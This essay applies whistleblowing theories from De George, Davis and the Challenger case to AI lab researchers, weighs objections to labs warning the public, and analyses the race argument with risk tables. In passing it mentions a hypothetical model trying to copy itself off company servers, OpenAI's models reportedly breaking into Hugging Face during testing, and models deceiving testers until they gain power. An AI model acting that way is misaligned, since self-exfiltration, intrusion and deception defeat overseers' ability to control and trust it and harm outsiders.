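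Richard De George, a philosopher who works on business ethics, proposed what he called a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. *DeGeorge's Conditions* quotes his wording, and TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, gives a fuller version. In outline, the conditions are:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told her superiors about her concern.
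3. If they did nothing, she has exhausted the channels within the company, including the board of directors.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will succeed, at a cost to herself that is not excessive.

An employee who meets the first three conditions may go public, but she is obliged to do so only if she also meets the last two.

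The fifth condition reflects a general rule, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people need not make huge personal sacrifices to promote the interests of others. Whistleblowing can require large sacrifices. Tyler Shultz went to a state regulator about Theranos, a blood-testing company that was deceiving regulators and investors about its products. The company's lawyers pursued him and his family, who spent hundreds of thousands of dollars as a result. It would be harsh to require this of someone who has little evidence and no prospect of stopping anything.

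### The Challenger launch and Davis's complicity theory

The standard case in engineering ethics is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the rubber seals in their joints would fail in cold weather. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* recounts that, the night before the launch, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12°C). They discussed this on a call with 34 people at three locations, according to TU Delft's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. NASA managers challenged the analysis and argued that Thiokol was in effect introducing new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation, NASA launched, and all seven astronauts died.

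Boisjoly had objected through the proper channels and was overruled. He became a whistleblower only after the disaster, when he testified before the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into it. The timing is awkward for De George's argument, because disclosure could no longer save the crew.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis used that testimony to test a different theory. He thought the standard theory, which closely resembles De George's, faced "a flood of exceptions". Whistleblowers often carry a heavier burden than any ordinary duty to help strangers would impose. Some reveal wrongs that threaten nobody with physical harm, and many fail to stop what they reveal. Yet people still tend to think they did what they should have.

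In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, Davis derives the obligation from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his account, an employee must go public when she believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Boisjoly's testimony makes sense on this account whether or not the commission believed him, because his silence would have helped to create a false official record, which would have been a further wrong.

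Defenders of the older theory reply that Davis has misread the famous cases. They have a point about Challenger, since NASA intended to fly more shuttles and an honest record could protect later crews. But Davis's theory also covers a witness who has no hope of protecting anyone, so it appeals to anyone who doubts that a warning about AI will change much.

### A pretraining researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10%

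Suppose a researcher works on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities by learning from an enormous amount of text. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She has told her manager and the head of safety. Both listened politely, and the work continues.

Extinction is a serious harm, but De George writes of harm that the product *will* do, and she thinks extinction probably won't happen. Read literally, his first condition would also have excluded Boisjoly, who could not be certain that the seals would fail, so it makes more sense to let a serious risk count. Her 10% covers the work of every lab, not just her own. Even if her employer's withdrawal would reduce the risk only to 9.5%, the company would be adding half a percentage point, or 40 million expected deaths, so she easily meets the first condition.

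She has also met the second condition, by telling her superiors, but not yet the third. De George's wording requires her to go as far as the board of directors, and she is well short of that. The TU Delft version is more lenient, because it requires only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. That would have helped Boisjoly, who had one night, more than it helps someone whose project runs for months. So she should write to the board, and if it does nothing, she may go public.

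She probably fails the fourth condition, because she cannot document a personal judgement that the risk is 10% in a way that would convince an impartial observer. She could meet the condition much more easily with a warning about what the company knows than with a prediction of catastrophe. For example, she might have a memo in which the executives put the risk at 10% and decided not to tell anyone, or the record of a test in which a model tried to copy itself off the company's servers, either of which a stranger could check.

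The fifth condition is even harder to meet. The heads of several labs have already said that AI could lead to extinction, so an employee who publicly agreed would probably change nothing and might lose her job. De George would therefore allow her to speak but not require it.

That is an odd result for a theory based on preventing harm. Even a one-in-a-million chance of averting the 10% risk would save hundreds of lives in expectation, and many people would think that worth losing a job for. De George instead asks whether she has good reason to expect success, and she plainly doesn't. His approach is probably safer, because a person who multiplies the chance of success by the number of lives at stake can justify almost any sacrifice, and a good deal of recklessness, if the catastrophe is large enough.

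A more serious difficulty arises when many employees are in her position. If 300 researchers each conclude that speaking out alone will achieve nothing, they all stay silent, even though they might achieve a lot together. A joint statement such as the Right to Warn letter raises the chance of success and spreads the personal risk, so a researcher who fails the fifth condition alone may meet it with her colleagues. She may at least owe it to the public to ask them to join her.

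Davis's theory drops the requirement that disclosure be likely to succeed. It also doesn't require documents that would persuade a stranger, although the researcher still needs good reason for what she believes. Her job makes her contribution hard to deny. She must still decide whether the company is doing something seriously wrong, and her 10% estimate does not answer that. She may accept the race argument and think her lab's bet is the least bad choice available. If so, she believes the work is dangerous but not wrong, and under Davis's theory she has no duty to reveal anything.

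Suppose instead she thinks the company wrongs people by putting them at risk without telling them. Davis would then require her to speak, whatever the odds, because her silence helps keep them ignorant. De George would still let her stay silent. If she thinks building AGI is itself wrong, the complicity view implies that only stopping the work would end her part in it, because training the model contributes to the wrong whether or not she speaks publicly.

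Davis's theory also has problems. It covers only current insiders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this counterintuitive because it implies that Edward Snowden was not a whistleblower. A researcher could escape the duty by resigning quietly, even though she would know just as much as before and the public would be no safer. Someone like Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, would have had no duty to warn the public once he had left. Davis also assigns the duty by contribution rather than knowledge. A safety researcher could argue that she has no part in the wrong because her work makes the model less dangerous, although she has probably seen more alarming test results than anyone in pretraining.

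Neither theory seems quite right for this case. De George too readily excuses a researcher on the grounds that her warning is unlikely to work, since that is true of almost any single warning about AI. Davis is too willing to let her resign without disclosing what she knows. But both would tell her to find out what her employer has already told the public, because repeating it would neither prevent harm nor end her complicity.

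### How far the Challenger comparison holds

Boisjoly and the pretraining researcher each learned of a danger through work, objected inside the company and watched the managers go ahead. When NASA complained about new launch criteria, the managers were treating the launch as the default and expecting the engineers to show that it was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. A lab that keeps training larger models until somebody proves the danger also puts the burden of proof on those who object.

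But Boisjoly had much stronger evidence for his warning. He could say which part might fail, how, and at what temperature, and the remedy was to wait for a warmer day. Nobody can give a comparable threshold at which AGI becomes unsafe. If a lab waits, a competitor may also go ahead, whereas NASA could have postponed the launch without a competitor launching in its place.

The cases also differ in who needs to be warned. The people in danger that night were seven astronauts who could have refused to board, so warning them would not have required going to the press. An AI researcher would have to warn everyone, and no one can opt out of the risk. Challenger is therefore better evidence that managers should listen to engineers than that engineers should go to the public.

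Hindsight also makes Boisjoly's case look easier than the researcher's, because the disaster proved him right within a day. Even if her estimate is exactly correct, there is a 90% chance that no extinction follows and she looks like a crank. The ACM's caution about misguided reporting should therefore apply to how carefully she weighed the evidence, not to whether the catastrophe happened.

### Licences, discipline and executives

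AI research is not a profession in the way structural engineering is. American states license engineers, who sign and seal the plans they are responsible for, and an engineer who loses the licence can no longer do that. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no disciplinary body can bar a researcher from training models. The ACM treats violations of its code as inconsistent with membership, but losing membership would probably have little effect on a researcher at a frontier lab.

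AI researchers can have professional duties beyond those in their contracts, even without a licence. Licensed professions look after the public in return for the state keeping unqualified people out, and AI researchers have made no such bargain. But the ACM bases its code on trust and addresses it to "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". A researcher has that trust, and the knowledge behind it, with or without a licence.

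*Ethics and the organizational person*, which defends the spirit of De George's approach against his critics, argues that engineers have no greater duty to protect public safety than any other employee in a relevant position. If that is right, neither the missing licence nor the job title matters. A company lawyer who read an alarming test report would have the same duty as the engineer who wrote it. Calling the duty "professional" would then be slightly misleading, since it would belong to informed insiders in general.

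Critics also complain that professional associations seldom enforce their codes, but a code can still help an engineer who follows it. Salvador Castro, a medical electronics engineer at Air-Shields, discovered a design flaw in an infant incubator that could have killed babies and was easy and cheap to fix. The company chose not to fix it, and fired him when he threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator. An IEEE society investigated the case and gave him an award in 2001, according to *Engineering Ethics*, and it promised to file a brief supporting him in court. This support had some value, but he had already lost his job. His case was also unusually clear, since the flaw was known and easily fixed and there was a regulator he could report it to. An association that wanted to back a researcher who warned of a 10% chance of extinction would have much less to investigate.

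A duty on researchers might also suit executives. A company could tell its staff that they were free to speak, publish little itself, and leave a junior researcher to risk her career by giving a warning that the chief executive could easily give. The professional societies do not allow this. The ACM code places a heightened responsibility on leaders, who include anyone with influence or managerial duties. The ACM also considers it unacceptable to set up processes that tend to enable violations of the code, and a policy that stopped staff from reporting risks would seem to be one. The NSPE applies its code to real persons instead of corporations, but points out that real persons set corporate policies.

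Some writers on engineering ethics would rather change organisations than expect individual engineers to be moral heroes. A lab could give every researcher a direct line to the board, which would let her meet De George's third condition quickly. It could also publish its employees' risk estimates anonymously, so that they could make their disagreements known without resigning or talking to a journalist.

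None of this excuses a company's leaders. A researcher has a duty to go public only because her superiors had the chance to deal with the danger and did not. They can also warn the public at less personal risk than she can, and more people would listen. De George allows that personal risk can release a junior researcher from the duty to warn, but it can hardly release the person who runs the company.

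## The case against a duty to warn the public

Some people deny that anyone should warn the public, in which case there is no need to decide whether executives or researchers should do it. They may think the danger is too speculative to warn anyone about, that warnings mainly help the companies that issue them, or that companies should tell the government instead of the public. The first and third reasons are hard to hold together, since a danger too speculative to warn the public about is probably too speculative to bring to the government.

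### A risk that might be zero

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that fear of an AI catastrophe goes beyond the evidence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will spread through society roughly as earlier technologies did, and calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk it discusses.

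In this argument, a risk is speculative if it may turn out to be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled which. A 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because further observations probably won't settle the question.

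Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual stories about misalignment depend on assumptions that research could test. In the most famous story, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They doubt that anyone would give such a system the chance. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

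Opponents of a duty to warn also object to putting numbers on the risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI risk has no record of similar events and no precise model, so any estimate is a personal judgement, and these judgements often differ by orders of magnitude. On this view, a lab that published its leaders' 10% estimate would be presenting a guess as if it were a measurement.

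This is a good reason to distrust the 10% estimate, but a much weaker reason to say nothing. The astronomers tracking the asteroid published their 2% estimate before they had better data, explained how uncertain it was, and then revised it. If its leaders' estimates range from 1% to 25%, a lab could likewise say so and add that no statistics support any of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor support disclosure. They call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, and they favor whistleblower protections and mandatory reports of harmful events. They oppose licensing powerful models, partly because they think a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they never meant to make light of adapting to AI, and that in an ideal world "AI as Technology"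 would have been a better title.

Their position had changed little by May 2026, when they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened, burdens people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. A law requiring labs to disclose what they believe about their own work would act on harms that have not happened, but it would not obviously have the other two features.

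Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids "at real risk", and they want the government to spread information quickly so that such places can improve their defences. Resilience therefore depends on warnings too, since a hospital can hardly prepare for an attack that nobody has told it about. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably cut only the paragraph on extinction from a lab's statement.

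Events since Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay have tested their reassurance that AI systems will be trusted only gradually. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company was still testing them, at the stage where a faulty system should not harm anyone else. However, ABC News reported that some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training (Fortune, 2026), which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies to behave. The break-ins show that testing can harm outsiders, but they fall far short of showing that a catastrophe is likely.

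The AI Futures Project rejects the whole approach in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputing that anyone can separate out speculative risks and then give them low priority. A critic on LessWrong argues in *AI is not normal technology* that some of the original essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

### What the surveys measure

Bengio concedes most of the complaint about numbers. Nobody can model scientific progress and politics together the way scientists model the climate, so the only figures available are people's judgements. Bengio trusts these about as much as he trusts economists' long-range forecasts. He wouldn't base policy on them alone, but he thinks they contain real information because experts' intuitions draw on what they know.

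He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite loss should make us believe in God. He says the chance here isn't tiny, because the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the risk of extinction-level harm at 5%. The loss doesn't have to be infinite either, since many lesser disasters would be bad enough.

In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, Fortune reported. The median rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number, but the wording apparently doubled the answer. Because these figures are medians, half of the respondents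 may have given much smaller numbers, or zero.

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers more risks in more detail. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

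The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to 12%, and the figure for misalignment fell to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

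We can learn almost nothing about extinction from these results. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify. One of the five risks that stayed above 10% was environmental harm, which has little to do with AI escaping human control. It would also be wrong to add the percentages together, because the same disaster could fall under several headings.

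The sample is also a problem. The researchers could calculate a response rate for only two of their four recruitment methods. In those two, 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The panel disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

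Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower numbers, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people. But even 0.01% is slightly higher than the 1 in 14,000 risk that Christopher Rogers failed to mention to Maree Whitaker. So anyone who calls the risk too small to mention has to argue that all such numbers are meaningless, as Narayanan and Kapoor more or less do, and not just that the experts' estimates are too high.

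### Doubting the danger and doubting the speaker

Even if the risk estimates are meaningless and the actual risk is zero, the labs could still have wronged people by keeping quiet about a risk they believed was real. Someone who posts a parcel he believes contains a bomb seriously wrongs the postman, even if the parcel is harmless.

Many computer scientists doubt the danger. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, has debated it with Bengio many times. Cal Newport, another computer scientist, does not believe that agents built on large language models could, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten our existence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, he is nonetheless furious with the labs. He thinks that leaders such as Altman and Amodei see themselves as prophets of a superintelligence that "will either heal the world or destroy it", and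 he tells his readers that this should make them angry. He can consistently hold both views because he is angry about what he thinks the builders believe.

Newport's reasoning does not work for every version of the duty. Hansson's right protects people from exposure to risk, and a technology that could never have hurt anybody arguably didn't expose them to any. However, a lab that believes the danger is real can't use this excuse in advance, because it doesn't know that the danger is unreal. It has to decide what to tell people based on the evidence it has, which it considers alarming.

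Recent statements from inside Anthropic make it hard to argue that the speakers don't mean what they say, which would be a better objection to a duty based on belief. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

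Amodei's own view is harder to summarise. He told CNN that he used to give a single probability because it was an easy way to say that there was "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high". He now prefers to say what the risk depends on. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reported that care and oversight could keep it very low, while unchecked competition could let the technology develop faster than the safeguards. He is still warning of danger, because he also says that the industry is moving too fast.

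### Warnings as advertising

The second objection is that even if the labs talk about danger a great deal, their warnings serve the companies. Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of people refusing machines, discussed Coxon's resignation in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026). He said that talk of existential risk, especially from inside Anthropic or OpenAI, reinforces the idea that AI is immensely powerful and will revolutionise everything. That suits companies seeking immense investment. He was also wary of stories about a rogue AI, because they distract from the company that created the conditions for it to go rogue, and from present harms such as data centres that raise people's bills.

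The strongest form of the objection is that a duty to warn would require labs to advertise. An investor who reads that a product might cause a catastrophe learns at least that its makers think it will work. On this view, each warning raises the lab's share price and makes its next model easier to fund. If so, a duty to warn would help labs build the systems they are warning about.

Some of this is surely true, but a motive for saying something does not make it false. A roofer who tells you that your roof is about to collapse will profit if you believe him, but he may still be right. His motive is a reason to check the roof yourself or ask another roofer who won't get the job. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that the executives may be serving themselves, but think it could be catastrophic to dismiss the danger for that reason.

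Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that neither the public nor independent experts have access to the advanced models that AI companies hold internally. She told a reporter, in remarks that Encode reproduces, that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use those models themselves. One remedy is Amodei's proposal that labs give independent evaluators permanent access to their systems, on the same terms as employees. The evaluators could then check claims that a system is dangerous as well as claims that it is safe. Both need checking because a company can profit from either, and one about to sell a product has at least as much reason to call it safe.

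The objection that warnings serve as advertising is also stronger against voluntary warnings than against a duty to give a full one. Tobacco companies don't write the warnings on their packets, and people don't mistake those warnings for advertisements. A lab that picks its own words can dwell on how powerful its system will be, but a full warning would also have to state the unknowns. It would have to include statements that make poor advertising, such as Hubinger's admission that there is no plan.

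### Rules that shut out rivals

A related charge is that the labs frighten people in order to get regulation that they can afford and smaller competitors can't. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. The worry is reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licences for powerful models would reduce competition and concentrate the market, whatever the motives of those who ask for them. Amodei's proposal that AI companies jointly limit how fast they develop the technology also looks much like a cartel to a rival.

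President Trump had a different complaint. On September 14, 2026, after the heads of several labs had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

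His question is a good one, but it doesn't support the theory that the warnings are a business strategy. Companies that wanted to get rich would not ask for rules that would bankrupt them. If Trump is right about the cost, the executives are speaking against their own interests, which is usually a reason to take people more seriously. A cynic could reply that the executives expect weak rules, or none, and enjoy the credit for asking. Dekeyser has a similar suspicion, since he thinks the companies would rather regulate themselves than have a government oversee them.

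The bills before Congress in September 2026 do not seem to favor the big labs, though lobbyists might change that before either passed. The Frontier Act would base its audits on a company's revenue and resources, which would presumably put most of the burden on the largest labs. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, which would rule out the declared aim of a company like Meta.

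A warning leaves every company as free to compete as before, since only a law can exclude a rival. A lab that worried about looking self-serving could publish what it believes about the danger without asking for any law. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore a reason to separate the warning from the lobbying, and to read any proposed law with care.

### Telling the government instead

Someone could accept that the danger is worth reporting and that the labs are sincere, and still think the public is the wrong audience. Unlike the public, a government can shut down a dangerous system. In June 2026 the White House invoked national security authority to force two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

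A government can also demand test records and send in its own experts, whereas a member of the public mostly has to take the company's word. Officials can hear, in confidence, details that would be dangerous to publish. If public warnings do cause panic or encourage competitors to hurry, warning only officials avoids those effects.

The Delphi panel seems to support this division of labour. For most risks, the experts rated the responsibility of governments and regulators at 4 or 5 out of 5, and that of affected members of the public at 2 or 3. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". But the panel was asked who should deal with each risk, not who should know about it. Saeri and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where the public is the most vulnerable but engineers and regulators are responsible for prevention. Passengers would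 still expect to be told if their airline thought its planes had a 10% chance of crashing.

People who think hard about what governments need tend to want both public disclosure and confidential reports to government. *Radical Optionality* argues that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments need years to build the institutions to manage it. Jack Clark of Anthropic summarised its proposals in his newsletter, *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026). They include transparency requirements, under which companies publish information about their systems, and reporting requirements, under which they share certain information with a government agency, with audits to follow. The confidential reports would supplement the public ones.

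Governments also have trouble justifying action based on private information. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government uses power legitimately only if it can justify doing so to people who disagree. A White House that takes a product offline worldwide because of a warning only it has heard is asking everyone else to trust it. So the sceptics' own principle seems to require telling the public at least the outline of the danger.

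### When the government does not act

The argument for telling the government depends heavily on the government acting, and in September 2026 the signs that it would were mixed at best. The White House had acted against two models in June. But Trump dismissed the executives' warnings within two days of Amodei's essay, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. WLRN reported that the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded in May that there was no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

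A lab that had told only the US government would at that point have told people who mostly were not going to act. It could then go to the public, as De George's employee may do after telling her superiors when they fail to act. But the lab would find it hard to know when to give up on the government, because governments rarely announce that they have decided to do nothing.

Labs could reduce the risk that a warning helps attackers by adopting a practice from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in someone's software commonly tells the maker first and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. A lab could similarly tell officials about an alarming test result before telling the public. It would have no reason to delay a general statement that its leaders think AGI could kill everyone, since attackers couldn't use that information.

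The democratic argument for telling the public was especially strong then, because voters were about to elect a new House. In a democracy, telling voters is how people get the government to listen, so it isn't really an alternative to telling the government.

Expert bodies depend on public warnings too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that logs AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), which was machine-written and relied on a news article, classed Coxon's warning as a hazard. The monitor did not test the warning, and it would have had nothing to log if Coxon had spoken only to officials.

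Finally, a government may want the technology for itself. *Radical Optionality* predicts that AI will have significant implications for national security, and officials who hope to gain a military advantage from a system have a reason to keep a warning about it secret. They also have no obligation to pass the warning on to people in other countries.

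## The case that warning is not enough

Some critics think labs owe the public more than a warning. On their view, a company that believes its work may kill everyone has to stop, and warning the public does not entitle it to continue.

Warning the public is not enough to make building AGI permissible, because nobody can use the warning to avoid the danger. A warning is sometimes enough when people can avoid the danger. For example, a cleaner may leave a floor wet if she puts up a sign, because people can then walk around the puddle.

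### Häggström's taxi driver

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so of course you say no.

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, then turns to Sam Altman, who at the time had yet to release GPT-5. He sees three differences between the two men's positions:

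- The driver's passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for an AI catastrophe.
- Far more is at stake for Altman. GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes, but it could put eight billion lives at risk instead of four.
- The driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the people he might kill.

Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has. The lack of permission clearly does. The lack of reliable odds probably does too, because Häggström holds that developers must show the risk is small, and a company cannot show that if it cannot estimate the risk.

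The stakes are harder to weigh, because the benefits of AI grow along with the danger. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, while about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, it would still be worth waiting 13 years to remove that 10% risk.

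Some risk has to be acceptable, since even crossing a street carries some. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name his, but he judges the current risk to be a double-digit percentage and far above anything he would accept. He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time, because at a 2% risk per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

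Labs test their models before release, but Häggström doubts that the tests can provide enough assurance. No finite set of tests covers every situation, a clever enough model could behave well only during tests, and testers have to run the model before they know that it is safe. This last worry proved justified eleven months later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. Voters would have to be warned first, but only their vote would give consent. Like Hansson, he does not want to give every person on earth a veto. He concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety is "morally impermissible".

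Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a starker claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superhuman AI, and "anyone" includes the most careful company. Häggström leaves room to argue about which risks are worth taking. But if the title is literally true, there are no benefits to weigh against the risk, because nobody would survive to enjoy them, and it would make no sense for a careful lab to build superhuman AI first.

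### The race argument

The labs' main reply is that stopping alone would not make anyone safer. At its best, the argument goes like this:

1. If the careful lab stops, somebody else will probably build AGI anyway.
2. The danger of AGI depends on how its makers build it, and the careful lab would build it more safely than its rivals.
3. By staying at the front, the careful lab also makes its rivals more careful.
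4. Its presence does not speed up the whole field enough to cancel these gains.
5. A lab should do whatever leaves humanity at the lowest risk.

So the careful lab should carry on.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers train a model, how closely they inspect it and whether they hold it back. He thinks good decisions can make the risk very small, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He also thinks one company can influence the rest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before somebody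 else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top.

The history of the labs supports Mowshowitz. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group decided to build the technology itself because it thought it would be more careful than the others, which cannot have been true of all of them. The result was four companies racing instead of one.

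### A careful lab and a careless rival

Suppose a careful lab's AGI would have a 10% chance of causing disaster and its rival's would have a 20% chance, and that only the first AGI matters. If the careful lab continues and is sure to finish first, the risk is 10%. If it stops, the risk is 20% multiplied by the chance that the rival still builds AGI. Continuing is therefore safer only if that chance is above 50%.

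But the careful lab can't be sure of winning. Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the careful lab has an even chance of winning, carrying on means a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is justified only if the rival has more than a 75% chance of building AGI on its own.

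By competing, the careful lab may also leave everyone less time for safety work. Suppose this raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 15% if the careful lab wins the race, and from 20% to 30% if its rival does. If each lab is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 22.5%. If the careful lab stops, the risk is at most 20%, even if its rival is certain to build AGI, so the careful lab should stop.

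| Careful lab's chance of winning | Increase in both labs' risk from racing | Rival's chance of getting there alone | Risk if the careful lab carries on | Risk if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | None | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | None | 90% | 15% | 18% |
| 50% | None | 70% | 15% | 14% |
| 50% | Half | 90% | 22.5% | 18% |
| 50% | Half | 100% | 22.5% | 20% |

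The example makes the race argument look better than it is by assuming that the danger ends with the first AGI. If the rival then builds its own, humanity has to survive both, and the chance of disaster is 28%. The careful lab would have done better to stop, unless its AGI could prevent the rival's or defend people against it. Much of Amodei's case therefore depends on his expectation that AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly.

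Nobody knows the real numbers, but with several companies only months apart, the chance that another lab would build AGI if one stopped seems high. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Häggström replies to this sort of argument that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. A leading lab that stopped might also persuade governments that the danger was real, which would make its rivals less likely to build AGI.

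Even a rival that was certain to build AGI might build it later if a competitor dropped out. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. But if the next lab is only three months behind, one company's departure may delay AGI by much less than a year.

Some people will reject the whole calculation, since "somebody else would have done it" is usually a poor excuse. Häggström thinks it explains what the labs do but doesn't justify it. He likens their behaviour to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betrayal but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. The labs can reply that if carrying on lowers everybody's risk from 18% to 15%, everybody has a reason to want it. It might even pass Hansson's test of working to each person's advantage. But a lab would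 have to show people the figures before it could honestly claim that they would agree.

### What would make a lab stop

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A lab that accepts the race argument should stop if its rivals do, or if it finds that it is no safer than they are. Häggström could presumably accept AGI from a lab that had shown the risk was small and had won the public's consent. Both sides could therefore support a lab that said in advance what would make it stop, as called for in Barnett's model statement.

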